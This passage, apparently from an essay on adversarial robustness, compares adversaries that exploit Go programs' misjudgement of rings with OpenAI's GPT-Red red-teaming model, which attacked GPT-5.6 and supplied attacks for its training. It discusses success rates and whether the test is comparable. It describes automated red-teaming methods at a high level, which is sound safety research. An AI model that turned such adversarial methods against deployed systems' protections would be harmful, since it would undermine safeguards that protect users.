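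Go adversaries also tend to find one kind of ring and keep refining it. The OpenAI result suggests a possible fix: training one Go adversary against several networks with different weaknesses. This might not work as well in Go, because most strong programs misjudge rings in much the same way.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios that neither had trained on, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, and GPT-5.6 didn't have the extra protections that OpenAI puts around its products. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection written by people.

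These are much better results than anyone has reported for a defended Go program facing a new adversary, but the tests aren't equivalent. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The defended Go network also beat the adversaries it had trained against, but it lost once the researchers trained those adversaries further. The equivalent test would be to continue training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6. If GPT-Red still succeeded only 4% of the time, there would be good reason to think that language models can avoid the pattern seen in Go.
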